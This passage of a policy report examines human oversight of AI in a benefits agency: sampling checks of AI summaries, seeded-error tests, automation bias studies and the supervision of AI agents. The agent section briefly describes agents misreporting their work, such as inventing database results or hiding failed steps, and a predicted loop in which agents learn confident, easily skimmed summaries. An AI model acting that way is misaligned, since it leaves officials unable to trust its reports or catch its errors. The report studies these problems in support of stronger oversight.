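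AI models usually count as black-box models, meaning people cannot see or easily understand how they turn inputs into outputs. A reviewer can't trace an invented diagnosis through a language model the way she can trace a wrong total through a spreadsheet. The Government Analysis Function therefore puts more weight on the design of the work and on experts who check the outputs. It recommends testing a model on data that wasn't used to design it, adding automatic checks for unexpected behaviour and reviewing the model regularly after launch. The approver also has to confirm that the agency has dealt with the risks and ethical issues, which may involve an ethics committee.

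### The regulator's controls

The controls in *Human review*, from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), concern the person affected by a decision as well as the quality of the output. One danger the ICO considers is a reviewer who defers to the system or cannot interpret it. The ICO was Britain's data protection regulator until 30 September 2026, when a new body, the Information Commission, took over its functions (Department for Culture, Media and Sport, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026).

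The ICO expects an organisation to write a test plan that states its sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and how much error it will tolerate. Reviewers need training, suitable qualifications, a manageable caseload and enough independence to influence senior managers. The organisation should also log when and why reviewers override the system.

Much of this matches the AQuA Book, including the emphasis on independence and documentation. But the ICO pays more attention to reviewers as a source of error. If developers use reviewers' corrections to improve the system, a reviewer who keeps changing accurate summaries can make the system worse. The ICO therefore wants a process for reviewing or overturning reviewers' decisions, in case a reviewer has gone "rogue".

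The AQuA Book is more helpful for checking whether the work answers the right question. An agency could meet every item on the ICO's list, with alert and independent reviewers, and still produce summaries that leave out how claimants cope on a bad day. It would be sensible to use both documents, since poor specifications and overworked reviewers are separate problems and fixing one does not fix the other.

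### A checking programme for the summaries

The agency should decide what counts as a fault, and how many faults it will accept, before it sees any results. Otherwise, whatever the system does may come to seem acceptable. The agency might define a serious fault as a false statement or omission that could change a decision, and accept such faults in up to 1 per cent of summaries. That would allow up to 100 seriously faulty summaries in every 10,000, so the commissioner should agree to the limit openly and not leave it to the technical team.

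The team next tests the system on closed cases that it did not use during design. Experienced officials read each file without seeing the AI summary and list the facts that a good summary must contain. The team then compares their list with the AI summary. This finds omissions better than asking officials whether a finished summary looks all right, but it can still miss some if the officials share a blind spot, such as a habit of ignoring letters from carers. In a short trial afterwards, officials could use the summaries but still read every file in full.

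Once the system is in regular use, the agency draws a random sample of summaries each month. A computer should choose them so that every summary has the same chance of selection and no manager can pick the tidy ones. The agency also selects extra cases where faults seem more likely or more harmful, such as files with handwritten evidence or claimants who could lose a payment they already receive. It should report the two sets separately, because the extra cases will probably contain more faults and combining the sets would make the overall fault rate look too high.

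For each selected summary, the reviewer first checks whether the file supports every statement, then reads through the file for anything important that the summary omits. The second check takes longer and is easier to skip, but it is the one that would reveal the missing operation.

She logs every check, including those that find nothing, because four faults in 300 checks is a much higher rate than four in 3,000. For each fault, she notes the type, severity, likely cause and which version of the system produced the summary. If three of the four faults involve the second page of a scanned letter, the scanning may be the cause, and the agency can search for other two-page letters.

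Reviewers also need to know whom to tell about serious errors. A reviewer can correct a misspelt drug name herself, but an invented diagnosis should reach someone with the power to pause the system, preferably the same day. The agency then has to find the decisions that relied on faulty summaries, ask officials to review those claims, and pay any arrears. This is easy to neglect once the developers have fixed the system, since the problem then seems to be over. The agency can find the affected decisions only if it has recorded which summary each official used.

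Finally, somebody has to decide whether to keep using the system. GovS 010 lists ending or suspending unfit work among the decisions that governance should cover. The ICO suggests agreeing on a fallback, such as a manual process, and on how long to use it while developers make repairs. A manual fallback works only if the agency still employs enough people who can summarise a file. The agency also has to revisit whether to keep using the system, because a model may become less reliable as new claims diverge from those used to develop it.

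### What a sample of 300 can show

To illustrate how much the agency can learn from a sample, suppose the system writes 10,000 summaries and 200 of them (2 per cent) contain a serious fault. Suppose also that a reviewer who checks a faulty summary has a 60 per cent chance of spotting the fault.

If reviewers check all 10,000, they will find about 120 faults and miss about 80. If they check a random 300, the sample will contain about six faulty summaries, and they will spot about four. But they are very likely to spot at least one. The chance that any one check finds a fault is 0.02 × 0.6, or 0.012. The chance that it finds nothing is therefore 0.988, and the chance that 300 checks in a row find nothing is 0.988 multiplied by itself 300 times, which is about 0.03. So the chance of finding at least one fault is

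1 − (1 − 0.02 × 0.6)^300 ≈ 0.97, or 97 per cent.

| | Check all 10,000 | Check a random 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Faults found, on average | 120 | 3.6 |
| Faults not found, on average | 80 | 196.4 |
| Chance of finding at least one fault | Almost 100% | 97% |
| Time needed, at 15 minutes a check | 2,500 hours | 75 hours |

The 15-minute figure comes from Hopkins's example of a hypothetical tool that saves ten minutes of drafting but needs 15 minutes of checking. At those rates, the agency would save about 1,667 hours by letting AI write the summaries and spend 2,500 hours checking them all. It might still check them all for the sake of accuracy, but it would no longer be saving time.

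The agency can only estimate how many faults there are. If reviewers find four in 300 summaries, the rate of spotted faults is 1.3 per cent. Dividing by 0.6, to allow for the faults they missed, gives an estimate of 2.2 per cent. But with so few faults, chance strongly affects the estimate, and the 95 per cent range is about 0.6 to 5.6 per cent. The agency would have good reason to check more summaries, but it would not yet have shown that the system breaks the 1 per cent limit.

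Suppose instead that the reviewers find no faults in 300 checks. By a common statistical shortcut called the rule of three, the upper 95 per cent bound on the rate of faults that reviewers would spot is then roughly 3/300, or 1 per cent. Since reviewers spot only 60 per cent of faults, the bound on all faults is (3/300)/0.6, or about 1.7 per cent. If the true rate were higher, a clean sample would turn up less than 5 per cent of the time. A clean sample of 300 therefore doesn't show that the system meets the agency's limit; that would take about 500 clean checks.

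These calculations assume that the sample is random, that the system does not change during the period, and that any false alarms reviewers raise are identified and removed. They also assume that reviewers would be as attentive when checking 10,000 summaries as when checking 300, which probably overstates how well full checking would work.

The most doubtful assumption is that reviewers are equally likely to spot every fault. Suppose half the faults are absurd figures, which reviewers spot 95 per cent of the time, and half are omissions, which they spot 25 per cent of the time. The average is still 60 per cent, but a sample of 300 in which reviewers found no faults would be consistent with omissions in up to (3/300)/0.25, or 4 per cent, of summaries. An agency that measured only the average could be much too confident that the faults hardest to spot are rare.

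### Measuring the reviewers with seeded errors

Counting the faults that reviewers find doesn't show how many they miss. One way to estimate this is to plant known faults, called seeded errors, in the reviewers' ordinary work. If a colleague plants 50 and the reviewers report 30 of them, the estimated detection rate is 60 per cent.

The estimate strongly affects what a sample can show. If reviewers spotted only 30 per cent of faults, the chance of finding at least one in the example would fall from 97 to 84 per cent, and a clean sample would be compatible with a fault rate as high as 3.3 per cent. Fifty seeded errors give only a rough estimate. If reviewers catch 30 of them, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46 to 73 per cent. The agency could narrow this range by planting more errors or combining results over several months.

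The ICO suggests a related exercise it calls "mystery shopping", in which somebody provides deliberately misleading information to test whether a reviewer's input is meaningful. It says little about how to run one. According to the AQuA Book, the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero uses a deliberately sabotaged model to teach staff from across government how to record quality checks. Such training may improve skills, but participants presumably know they are looking for faults. Hopkins asks whether reviewers catch realistic failures "under the conditions in which they work", and answering that requires planting errors in a normal day's caseload.

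The seeds have to resemble the system's real faults, including its omissions. If they are all absurd figures, the test will overstate how well reviewers catch real faults. They should also be rare, because people who find a fault in every fifth summary will probably look harder than people who find one a week. Reviewers should know that the agency plants errors, though not where, and the agency must remove every seed before an official uses the summary. Disciplining individuals over their scores would be unwise, because a reviewer who feared for her job might start flagging anything slightly unusual, which would raise her detection rate but make her less useful.

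### What sampling does for one claimant

The sample is not much help to a woman whose summary is faulty. There is a 3 per cent chance that it includes her summary, and the reviewer would then have a 60 per cent chance of spotting the fault. The overall chance of catching the fault is therefore less than 2 per cent, compared with 60 per cent if reviewers checked every summary.

Sampling can still protect people indirectly. If the agency traces a fault to two-page letters, it can correct every summary that involved such a letter, including many that no reviewer looked at. If repairs halved the fault rate, they would prevent about 100 faults in each later batch of 10,000, nearly as many as full checking would catch, with far less work. Someone who values oversight only for its results might therefore choose to check a good sample, repair faults promptly, and spend the time saved on the cases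 where a mistake would do most harm.

Someone who thinks every claimant is owed a human decision cannot accept these checks as a substitute. In the example, 9,700 people get no attention from a reviewer, and checking all 10,000 summaries would still not meet the obligation, because verifying a summary is not deciding a claim. Proportionality is also a weaker argument here. An agency can sensibly check low-risk cases less often, but if people are owed a human decision as persons, someone with a simple, low-risk claim is owed one as much as anyone else.

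The ICO's draft *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) similarly rejects ad hoc spot-checking as meaningful human involvement, because some decisions then get no check. Under this draft, a person should consider each decision before it takes effect, look at the relevant data and have the authority to change the result. Spot-checking also does not satisfy the right to human intervention after an automated decision, according to the ICO's draft *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), because that right is for the affected person to exercise, and she cannot trigger a spot check.

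ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) presents this guidance as a consultation draft that will inform a statutory code. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, the code is not expected to take effect until 2027. ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still listed the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

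The draft concerns decisions, not summaries. The agency can therefore check only a sample of the summaries without making its decisions solely automated, as long as an official properly considers each claim. Sampling tests the tool, and the official still decides the claim. This doesn't work if the official reads only the summary. She may think hard about the claim and take full responsibility for refusing it without learning that the operation failed.

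### Records that let someone question the check

Sampling helps accountability more than it helps the individual claimant, because it produces evidence about the whole system. But accountability also requires what Bovens calls a forum, which can question the agency about that evidence. The forum needs more information than a signature provides.

The ICO's work on recruitment shows that a signature or click may not mean a person has considered the decision. Most of the employers described in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* thought they were using automated scores only to support human decisions, but the ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to review candidates with low scores. In its case study, a manager looks carefully at candidates the tool has marked green and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated,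 although the manager clicked to make each one. A log of names and results would not show which candidates she had considered.

A person may also sign off one version of a document while a different version is sent out. In *JMOR Properties v Artist Alley Townhomes*, another of Hopkins's cases, a Florida lawyer told an appeal court that he had found invented legal authorities in an AI-generated draft and prepared a corrected version. The court received the uncorrected draft. Hopkins wants organisations to tie each approval to a specific version, so that any later change is visible.

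For the summaries, a tribunal or auditor would need several records.

| Record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| The exact summary checked, and the version of the system that wrote it | Is this what the official used? |
| The file as it stood, and the documents the reviewer opened | Could she have seen the fault? |
| The acceptance limit and sampling plan, with dates | Did the agency change its standard after seeing the results? |
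| Each finding, including "no fault", and the reasons for difficult ones | Why did she accept the summary? |
| Caseloads and results from seeded errors | Was she in a position to catch the fault? |
| Who received the finding, and what they decided and why | Why did the agency keep using the system? |
| Corrections to earlier claims | Has everyone affected had their claim put right? |

The AQuA Book recommends keeping a log of each decision, when and why it was made, and who signed it off. It also recommends an assurance statement that describes the checks and the known limitations of the work, which should include whether a deadline prevented proper checking. The approver can examine these records before signing, and others can use them later to ask whether she should have signed.

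Records also have to reach people with authority over the system. Under GovS 010, the analyst and the assurer answer to the commissioner for each piece of work. The senior officer for analysis answers to the department's accounting officer, usually its most senior official, who answers to Parliament and the public for its use of public resources. An auditor could use the log to find where in this chain a warning stopped.

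After its quality assurance failed to detect an error in schools' funding allocations for 2024–25, the Department for Education investigated internally, then commissioned an independent review. It published the review, which let people outside the department see why the checks had missed the error.

Even detailed records can show only that a reviewer opened the doctor's letter, not that she read it. If she has to give reasons, she may paste "file read, no concerns" into 200 entries. The ICO's override log could also make reviewers more reluctant to disagree with the system because accepting its output becomes the easier choice, as Sterz and colleagues warned about similar reports. The agency could reduce that difference in effort by asking for short, specific reasons in a random sample of cases where reviewers agreed with the system. Its auditors could then compare those reasons with the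 files.

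## Whether human reviewers catch AI errors

An agency's records can show that an official opened the doctor's letter, but the case for oversight as a means to better decisions depends on whether she catches the machine's mistakes and corrects more mistakes than she introduces.

Suppose the system recommends 1,000 refusals, of which 20 are wrong. An official who spots 60 per cent of the errors corrects 12 of them. But if she also overturns 5 per cent of the 980 correct refusals, she adds 49 errors, and the agency ends up with 57 wrong decisions instead of 20. To reduce the number of wrong decisions, she would have to overturn fewer than 12 of the 980, or about 1.2 per cent. This gets harder as the system improves, because there are fewer errors to find and more correct refusals that she could overturn by mistake.

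Some mistakes do more harm than others, which the total number of errors doesn't show. Paying someone who narrowly fails to qualify usually does less harm than leaving a disabled woman without an income, so an agency might accept several wrongful awards to prevent one wrongful refusal. It still needs to know roughly how many of each error its officials make.

### How attention and skill wear away

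Automation bias means relying too readily on a machine. An official with this bias might read a doctor's letter that contradicts the system's recommendation and conclude that the doctor is exaggerating, or she might never open the letter. Some deference is sensible. If the system is right about 98 claims in 100 and the official about 90, she will usually do better to follow it when she is unsure. But her job is to catch the system's two errors, and she will miss them if she defers out of habit.

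*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how badly wrong AI suggestions can mislead reviewers. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated only 20 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 80 per cent when it was correct. Experience protected radiologists only partly, since the accuracy of the most experienced still fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

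Reviewers can also lose vigilance, even if they don't particularly trust the system. Suppose a system wrongly refuses one claim in 200 and an official reviews 40 files a day. She encounters about one error a week, so she finds nothing nearly every time she checks a file closely, and she may never learn what she missed unless somebody appeals. Her attention may drift quickly. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, in The Parliament Magazine, reports that the Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes.

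Skills also fade when people stop using them. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation, because the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets for the moments when she must take over. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found signs of this among doctors in Poland. The doctors found at least one potentially precancerous growth in about 28 per cent of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI, and in about 22 per cent of those they performed without AI afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload might explain part of the fall.

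Melbye, Rudebeck and Pasterkamp (2026), in *Chest auscultation*, worry that doctors will similarly lose the ability to interpret heart and lung sounds. They suggest that doctors compare the machine's interpretation with what they hear for themselves, which would keep them practising. This is a reasonable way to preserve the skill, but it may not help doctors catch the machine's errors.

### A heart-sound AI that stopped working

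In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors notice when a system that has worked well begins to fail. They asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI system's help, and told them that the system had been 96 per cent accurate in validation. But the researchers had edited the system's recommendations so that they were correct for 90 per cent of the first ten recordings, 60 per cent of the next ten, 50 per cent of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they paired each sound with the visual trace of a different recording, as a further sign that something was badly wrong.

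Half the participants, chosen at random, saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The others classified each sound themselves, then saw the AI's answer and could revise their own. Making people commit to an answer first is a form of "cognitive forcing", a common proposal for reducing automation bias.

The participants' average accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. There were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong in the last block, so they must have followed its advice 42 per cent of the time. At the start, they would have scored higher by always agreeing with the AI. Later they did better than the AI, but worse than people in the cognitive-forcing group had done before seeing its answers. That group's unassisted accuracy did not decline significantly across the blocks, so harder recordings can't easily explain the fall. More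 likely, the AI's bad advice led people away from correct answers.

Judging before seeing the AI's answer did not help overall. In the last block, people who judged first scored 52 per cent, against 65 per cent for those who saw the AI's answer at the start. Their confidence in their own first answers had dropped sooner than their trust in the system, and Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96 per cent accuracy led them to doubt themselves instead of the AI. An official who reads that a benefits system has passed extensive testing might react the same way.

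Only six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the system was getting worse. When the researchers asked directly, 18 said they had noticed. An overseer who distrusts a single answer can correct it, but she won't report a failing system unless she sees that the failures are connected.

Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible standards for successful oversight. The person and the AI together might have to do better than the AI alone, or only no worse than the person would have done unaided. Participants did not improve on the AI when it was working well, and they did worse with it than they would have done alone when it was working badly.

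The experiment has important limits. Eighteen of the 48 participants were final-year medical students, although experience made no difference to the results. All the participants worked in a quiet room with no patient to examine, and a real patient's breathlessness might make a doctor question a "normal" result. The AI's reliability always declined very steeply and in the same order. A real malfunction could be subtler and intermittent, which would probably make it harder to notice. The AI's accuracy and the matching of sound and image both fell sharply in the last block, so the results there can't show which caused the trouble.

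### Wrong advice from a language model

A large language model such as ChatGPT can give a fluent argument for a wrong diagnosis, which could plausibly be more persuasive than a heart-sound classifier's one-word answer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in how language models work and how to evaluate their output. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, chosen at random, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

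Doctors given sound AI recommendations scored 85 per cent for their diagnostic reasoning, while those given some faulty ones scored 73 per cent, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The doctors' top choice was the right diagnosis in 90.5 per cent of cases in the first group and 76.1 per cent in the second. If both groups did equally well on the three cases where both had sound advice, the second group still chose the right diagnosis in about 62 per cent of the cases where the AI was wrong. So doctors often reached the right diagnosis despite faulty advice, but they were much less reliable than when the advice was sound.

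NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that use of the AI was optional and that about 70 per cent of participants used it. The trial had no group that worked without AI, so some of the gap between doctors who received good advice and those who received bad advice may be due to the good advice helping. The trial also cannot show whether the doctors who received bad advice would have done better with none.

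*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up study, tested a remedy on 72 doctors, again with errors in three of the six recommendations. One group saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of its answer to each case. Three other language models produced the ratings. This group scored 7.6 points higher than doctors who saw only the recommendations, but the size of the benefit is quite uncertain, with a 95 per cent range of 1.4 to 13.9 points.

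The rating showed doctors which answers deserved a closer look, whereas general AI training can only teach them that some answers will be wrong. A benefit agency could similarly use other models to flag doubtful recommendations. But officials would then deserve only part of the credit for finding errors, and they might check less carefully when nothing was flagged. If all the models misread the same kind of handwritten letter, officials would get no warning of the error.

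### Overruling the machine without improving on it

These doctors often followed the AI too readily. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) found a different problem. The researchers, mostly from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023.

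The researchers had 528 people do timed sums and play a game in which they decided how much borrowed money to return. They then showed each professional 12 pairs of these people and asked whom to hire or lend to. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. About a third of the professionals worked alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" one that strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

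The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair system than the discriminatory one, and they often overruled both. Even when the system rated one applicant two grades higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned more by always agreeing with the AI.

Despite this overruling, the discriminatory advice affected the professionals' choices. Professionals working alone tended to favour women, while those with the generic system discriminated against women and against Italians. The fair system removed the gender gap but not the preference for Germans. The professionals' own preferences influenced their choices in every group, and neither system changed how strongly.

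So people can make independent decisions without correcting what oversight is supposed to correct. In interviews with 13 of the participants, some said they saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the study, recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. This seems worth trying, since officials who don't know they refuse more men than women have little reason to change.

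The tasks were artificial, and the professionals earned only about five euros each. They might have taken more care if their decisions had affected someone's actual job or loan. But a real employer could have put more pressure on them to follow its preferences.

### Where people and machines did better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together tended to improve results when people were better than the AI at the task and to worsen them when the AI was better. Most of the experiments tested AI systems older than today's language models, and few gave people an interface designed to help them disagree with the AI.

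A more recent trial suggests that such an interface can help. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, had 70 American doctors diagnose written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. After the doctor and the AI had each analysed a case, the AI listed where they agreed and disagreed and critiqued each diagnosis. Doctors scored 85 per cent when they saw the AI's analysis first, 82 per cent when they gave their own first, and 75 per cent with conventional resources alone. An earlier study using the same cases and an ordinary language model found no significant improvement.

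The AI alone scored 87 per cent, which was not significantly different from the score of either group of doctors who used it. The trial therefore did not show that the doctors improved on the AI's answers, although the AI helped the doctors. It measured the quality of the final answers and did not count how many of the AI's errors the doctors caught. Among the doctors who answered before consulting the AI, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the consultation and fell in 12.

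Everett and colleagues think the customised system was itself anchoring on the doctor's input. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when the doctor went first, but only 3 per cent of the time when the AI went first. An agency that wants a real second opinion should probably withhold the official's view from the system.

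Some of the best evidence that people add something comes from child protection. *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports an experiment, with a sample of 4,681, that randomly varied whether staff had an algorithm's support when deciding which cases to investigate. Access to the algorithm reduced children's hospital admissions for injuries by 21 per cent and also reduced the agency's surveillance of Black children. The staff did not simply follow the algorithm's predictions. Notes of their discussions suggest that it drew their attention to other relevant information, and simulations suggest that people and the algorithm together would do better than the algorithm alone.

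The trial did not randomly assign human review, so the 21 per cent figure measures the effect of adding the algorithm to the staff's work. The evidence for what the staff added to the algorithm's work comes from the simulations. Still, the trial studied staff working with real families, and the researchers measured injuries rather than test scores.

Several things seem to affect whether reviewers catch errors, although these studies differ from those where reviewers did less well in too many ways to isolate any one factor. Independent information is probably the most important. The child protection staff appear to have used information that complemented the prediction, while someone listening to a heart sound had little except the recording. An official who can telephone the claimant is in a much better position to catch an error than one who sees only the AI's summary.

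The effect of a reviewer's expertise depends on whether the AI's advice is good. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that suggestions from language models improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not of specialists, and that biased suggestions sharply reduced the benefit. Among radiologists, those with little experience lost the most from bad advice. A benefits agency that used AI so that it could employ less experienced staff might therefore make better decisions on average but become worse at catching the system's errors. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) mentions a randomised trial in which chatbots helped benefits caseworkers answer factual questions when the chatbots were accurate, but an agency would still have to deal with the inaccurate answers.

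Catching errors also takes time. The Pakistani doctors had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, and those in the trial by Everett and colleagues took about 11. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people are more likely to defer to an AI as its output becomes harder to verify. Officials with four minutes to review a long file would probably do worse than the doctors in these trials.

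The effect of incentives is less clear. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had money at stake but still often ignored advice that would have earned them more. Incentives at work may instead encourage people to accept a system's advice. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) argues that officials find this socially and practically sensible where managers reward speed and standard results. Spatola also reports from his own research that systems that gave direct answers, rather than supporting deliberation, were associated with greater reliance over time. He also found that people who had come to rely on them became worse at detecting even obvious errors.

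### What a low override rate hides

Agencies often know how frequently their officials override a system, but a very low rate is not by itself a reason for reassurance or alarm. Suppose three agencies each review 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations and overturn 20 of them.

| | Wrong recommendations | Errors the officials correct | Correct recommendations they overturn | Wrong decisions after review |
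|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate system, skilled officials | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor system, passive officials | 200 | 20 | 0 | 180 |
| Accurate system, officials who override at random | 20 | Usually 0 or 1 | About 20 | About 40 |

All three agencies have an override rate of 2 per cent, but the first has excellent oversight, the second lets through nine-tenths of the errors, and the third would do better without its officials. A high rate can be equally uninformative. The professionals in Italy and Germany often overruled a discriminatory system but did not prevent discrimination.

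If the share of recommendations that officials override falls from 5 to 2 per cent over a year, it could mean that the developers improved the system or that the officials stopped checking its recommendations. The agency can learn more by having experienced officials decide a random selection of files without seeing what the system recommended. Comparing their decisions with the originals shows which errors the first officials missed and which correct recommendations they wrongly changed. The agency can also plant errors in the recommendations and count how many the officials catch.

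Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest tracking other signs of passive review, such as officials spending no more time on complicated cases than on simple ones, or ceasing to ask for more information when the stakes rise. These measures can also mislead, because an official who knows that the agency times her may leave a file open without reading it. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data against staff.

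### Supervising a system that acts

Checking a single recommendation is already difficult, and checking is harder when the AI carries out a series of steps. Suppose the benefit agency instead has an AI agent that requests a claimant's medical records, reads them, works out the entitlement, changes the payment record and drafts a letter. If the agent retrieves the records of someone with a similar name, it may do every later step carefully and still get it wrong, because it is using the wrong person's records. An official who sees only the letter is unlikely to discover the mistake.

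Mitchell and colleagues argue that an official supervising an agent has to do several things at once: remember what the agent was supposed to do, follow what it has done so far, judge the step it now proposes and imagine what might go wrong afterwards. The agent may produce text faster than she can read it. It may also misreport its work, for example by inventing the result of a database search or concealing that a step failed. If it keeps asking for permission, she may develop "approval fatigue" and start approving its requests without paying attention.

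*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that agents can produce right outputs for wrong reasons, so users need to examine how an agent worked as well as what it produced. For example, an agent that refused a claim correctly, but only because it misread a date, could wrongly refuse the next one.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) provides some direct evidence that people overestimate how well they supervise AI agents. Its 36 participants oversaw agents that wrote software. The software sometimes contained defects that caused no visible failure. Participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed such a defect. Their confidence was about the same in every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. An agency would therefore learn little about the quality of its oversight by asking officials whether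 they felt in control.

Mitchell and colleagues think the problem can get worse over time. People who use an agent get less practice at the underlying work, so they become less able to supervise the agent. If developers then treat users' approvals as a sign of success and train on them, tired or careless approvals may reward the agent for confident summaries that are easy to skim. That would make its mistakes harder for later users to see. Mitchell and colleagues predict this feedback loop in a position paper, based on related research, but have not measured it.

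They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for someone to evaluate, while a person using an agent has to decide whether to authorise actions in a plan already under way. This difference is real, but it does not show that people can't adapt, and some of their evidence comes from self-reports.

They recommend requiring an official's approval only for the most important steps, letting the agent finish a logical unit of work before showing the official everything it changed, and having officials regularly do some cases without AI. The benefit agent, for example, might be allowed to gather records freely but not to stop a payment until an official has seen whose records it used. They also recommend that officials record their own view before seeing the agent's. The heart-sound experiment is a reason for caution,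 because people who had already reached the right answer still abandoned it. An agency might do better to make officials explain any change from their first answer, or to send the disagreement to a colleague, but it would need to test those ideas too.

### A trial for one workplace

Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the AI Act, argued that organisations should rely on human monitors only where they have proved effective at preventing harm in the case at hand. The benefit agency could test this by randomly assigning claims to officials who see the system's recommendation from the start, officials who decide before seeing it, and officials who never see it. Ideally, the system would decide a fourth group of claims without prior review, and claimants would keep the usual right of appeal. British law restricts fully automated decisions based on health data, so the agency might have to let an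 official decide the claims in this group and record what the system would have decided.

The agency would also need to know which recommendations were wrong. It could plant errors in some recommendations and compare how many each group caught. To find real errors, independent officials would decide a random sample of the claims again from the full file, because appeals would reveal only some of the mistakes.

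The main outcome should be harm to claimants. The agency could count wrongful refusals, weeks claimants went without money they were due, and serious consequences such as eviction. It should also record delays, because a careful review that adds two months to every claim hurts people. It should count wrongful awards too, so that officials could not appear successful by approving everyone.

For such a trial to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in wrongful refusals from 2 to 1 per cent, the agency would need to establish the right answer for about 2,300 claims in each group. It would need more claims if it assigned whole teams to each arrangement, but that might be wise because officials who switched between arrangements could carry habits from one to the other. The trial should last long enough for the novelty to wear off, perhaps a year, and include occasional tests of how well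 officials decide claims without the system.

Even a clear result would apply only to that system and the conditions in which those officials worked. If managers later halved the time allowed for each file, officials might stop catching errors they had caught in the trial. A major update to the system would also be a reason to repeat at least the test with planted errors, since officials who had learned to recognise the old version's mistakes might not recognise the new version's.

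## What affected people want, and how much accuracy a human requirement may cost

The benefit agency could use a trial to measure how many mistakes each arrangement produces, but the trial wouldn't show whether claimants mind having a machine decide, or how many extra mistakes they would accept to have a person decide instead. Researchers have asked members of the public versions of both questions, mostly about hypothetical decisions.

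### Why people ask for a person

*A cold, technical decision-maker* (Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues, 2020) was an early attempt to hear people's reasons at length. In late 2019 the researchers held five three-hour workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants discussed AI in stroke diagnosis, job screening, credit scoring and law enforcement.

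Participants expected AI to be fast and consistent but rigid. Many wanted a person they could ask for an exception, for example because a child's accident had left a family with large medical bills. Woodruff and colleagues call this "negotiability". Unlike in an ordinary appeal, the claimant accepts that the official applied the rules correctly but asks her to make an exception. Some participants even liked human inconsistency, since a second phone call might produce a better answer. Wanting this flexibility for oneself is understandable, but it is harder to defend as public policy, because the people who get exceptions may be the ones who argue best.

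When considering strokes, participants often put accuracy first. One said a good explanation is little consolation "if you're already in a casket". Another said they would never give an AI full authority over a decision about health or liberty.

These workshops took place before most people had used a chatbot, and the researchers exaggerated some trade-offs to get people talking. The workshops also don't show whether participants wanted a human decision-maker for its own sake or because they expected a person to decide better. Participants who thought a machine could not judge an applicant's character had reason to prefer a human even if they cared only about results.

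### When the machine is said to be just as accurate

Later researchers tried to separate the two by telling people that the human and the machine perform equally well, which turns the first round of the matching test into a survey question.

*Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) reports a British study of 1,462 participants, about half of whom claimed Universal Credit. Those who answered for themselves rated whether they would rather have a public servant or an AI program decide a benefits claim, from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). When the AI was no faster and wrongly rejected no more people, the average answer was 45.4, a slight preference for the public servant.

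Claimants were less willing than non-claimants to let the AI decide, by an average of 5.7 points across 20 combinations of speed and accuracy. The gap was 5.9 points in a similar American study. Non-claimants also overestimated claimants' willingness, even when researchers paid them for correct guesses. An agency that consulted only the general public could conclude that its claimants were more willing to let AI decide than they were.

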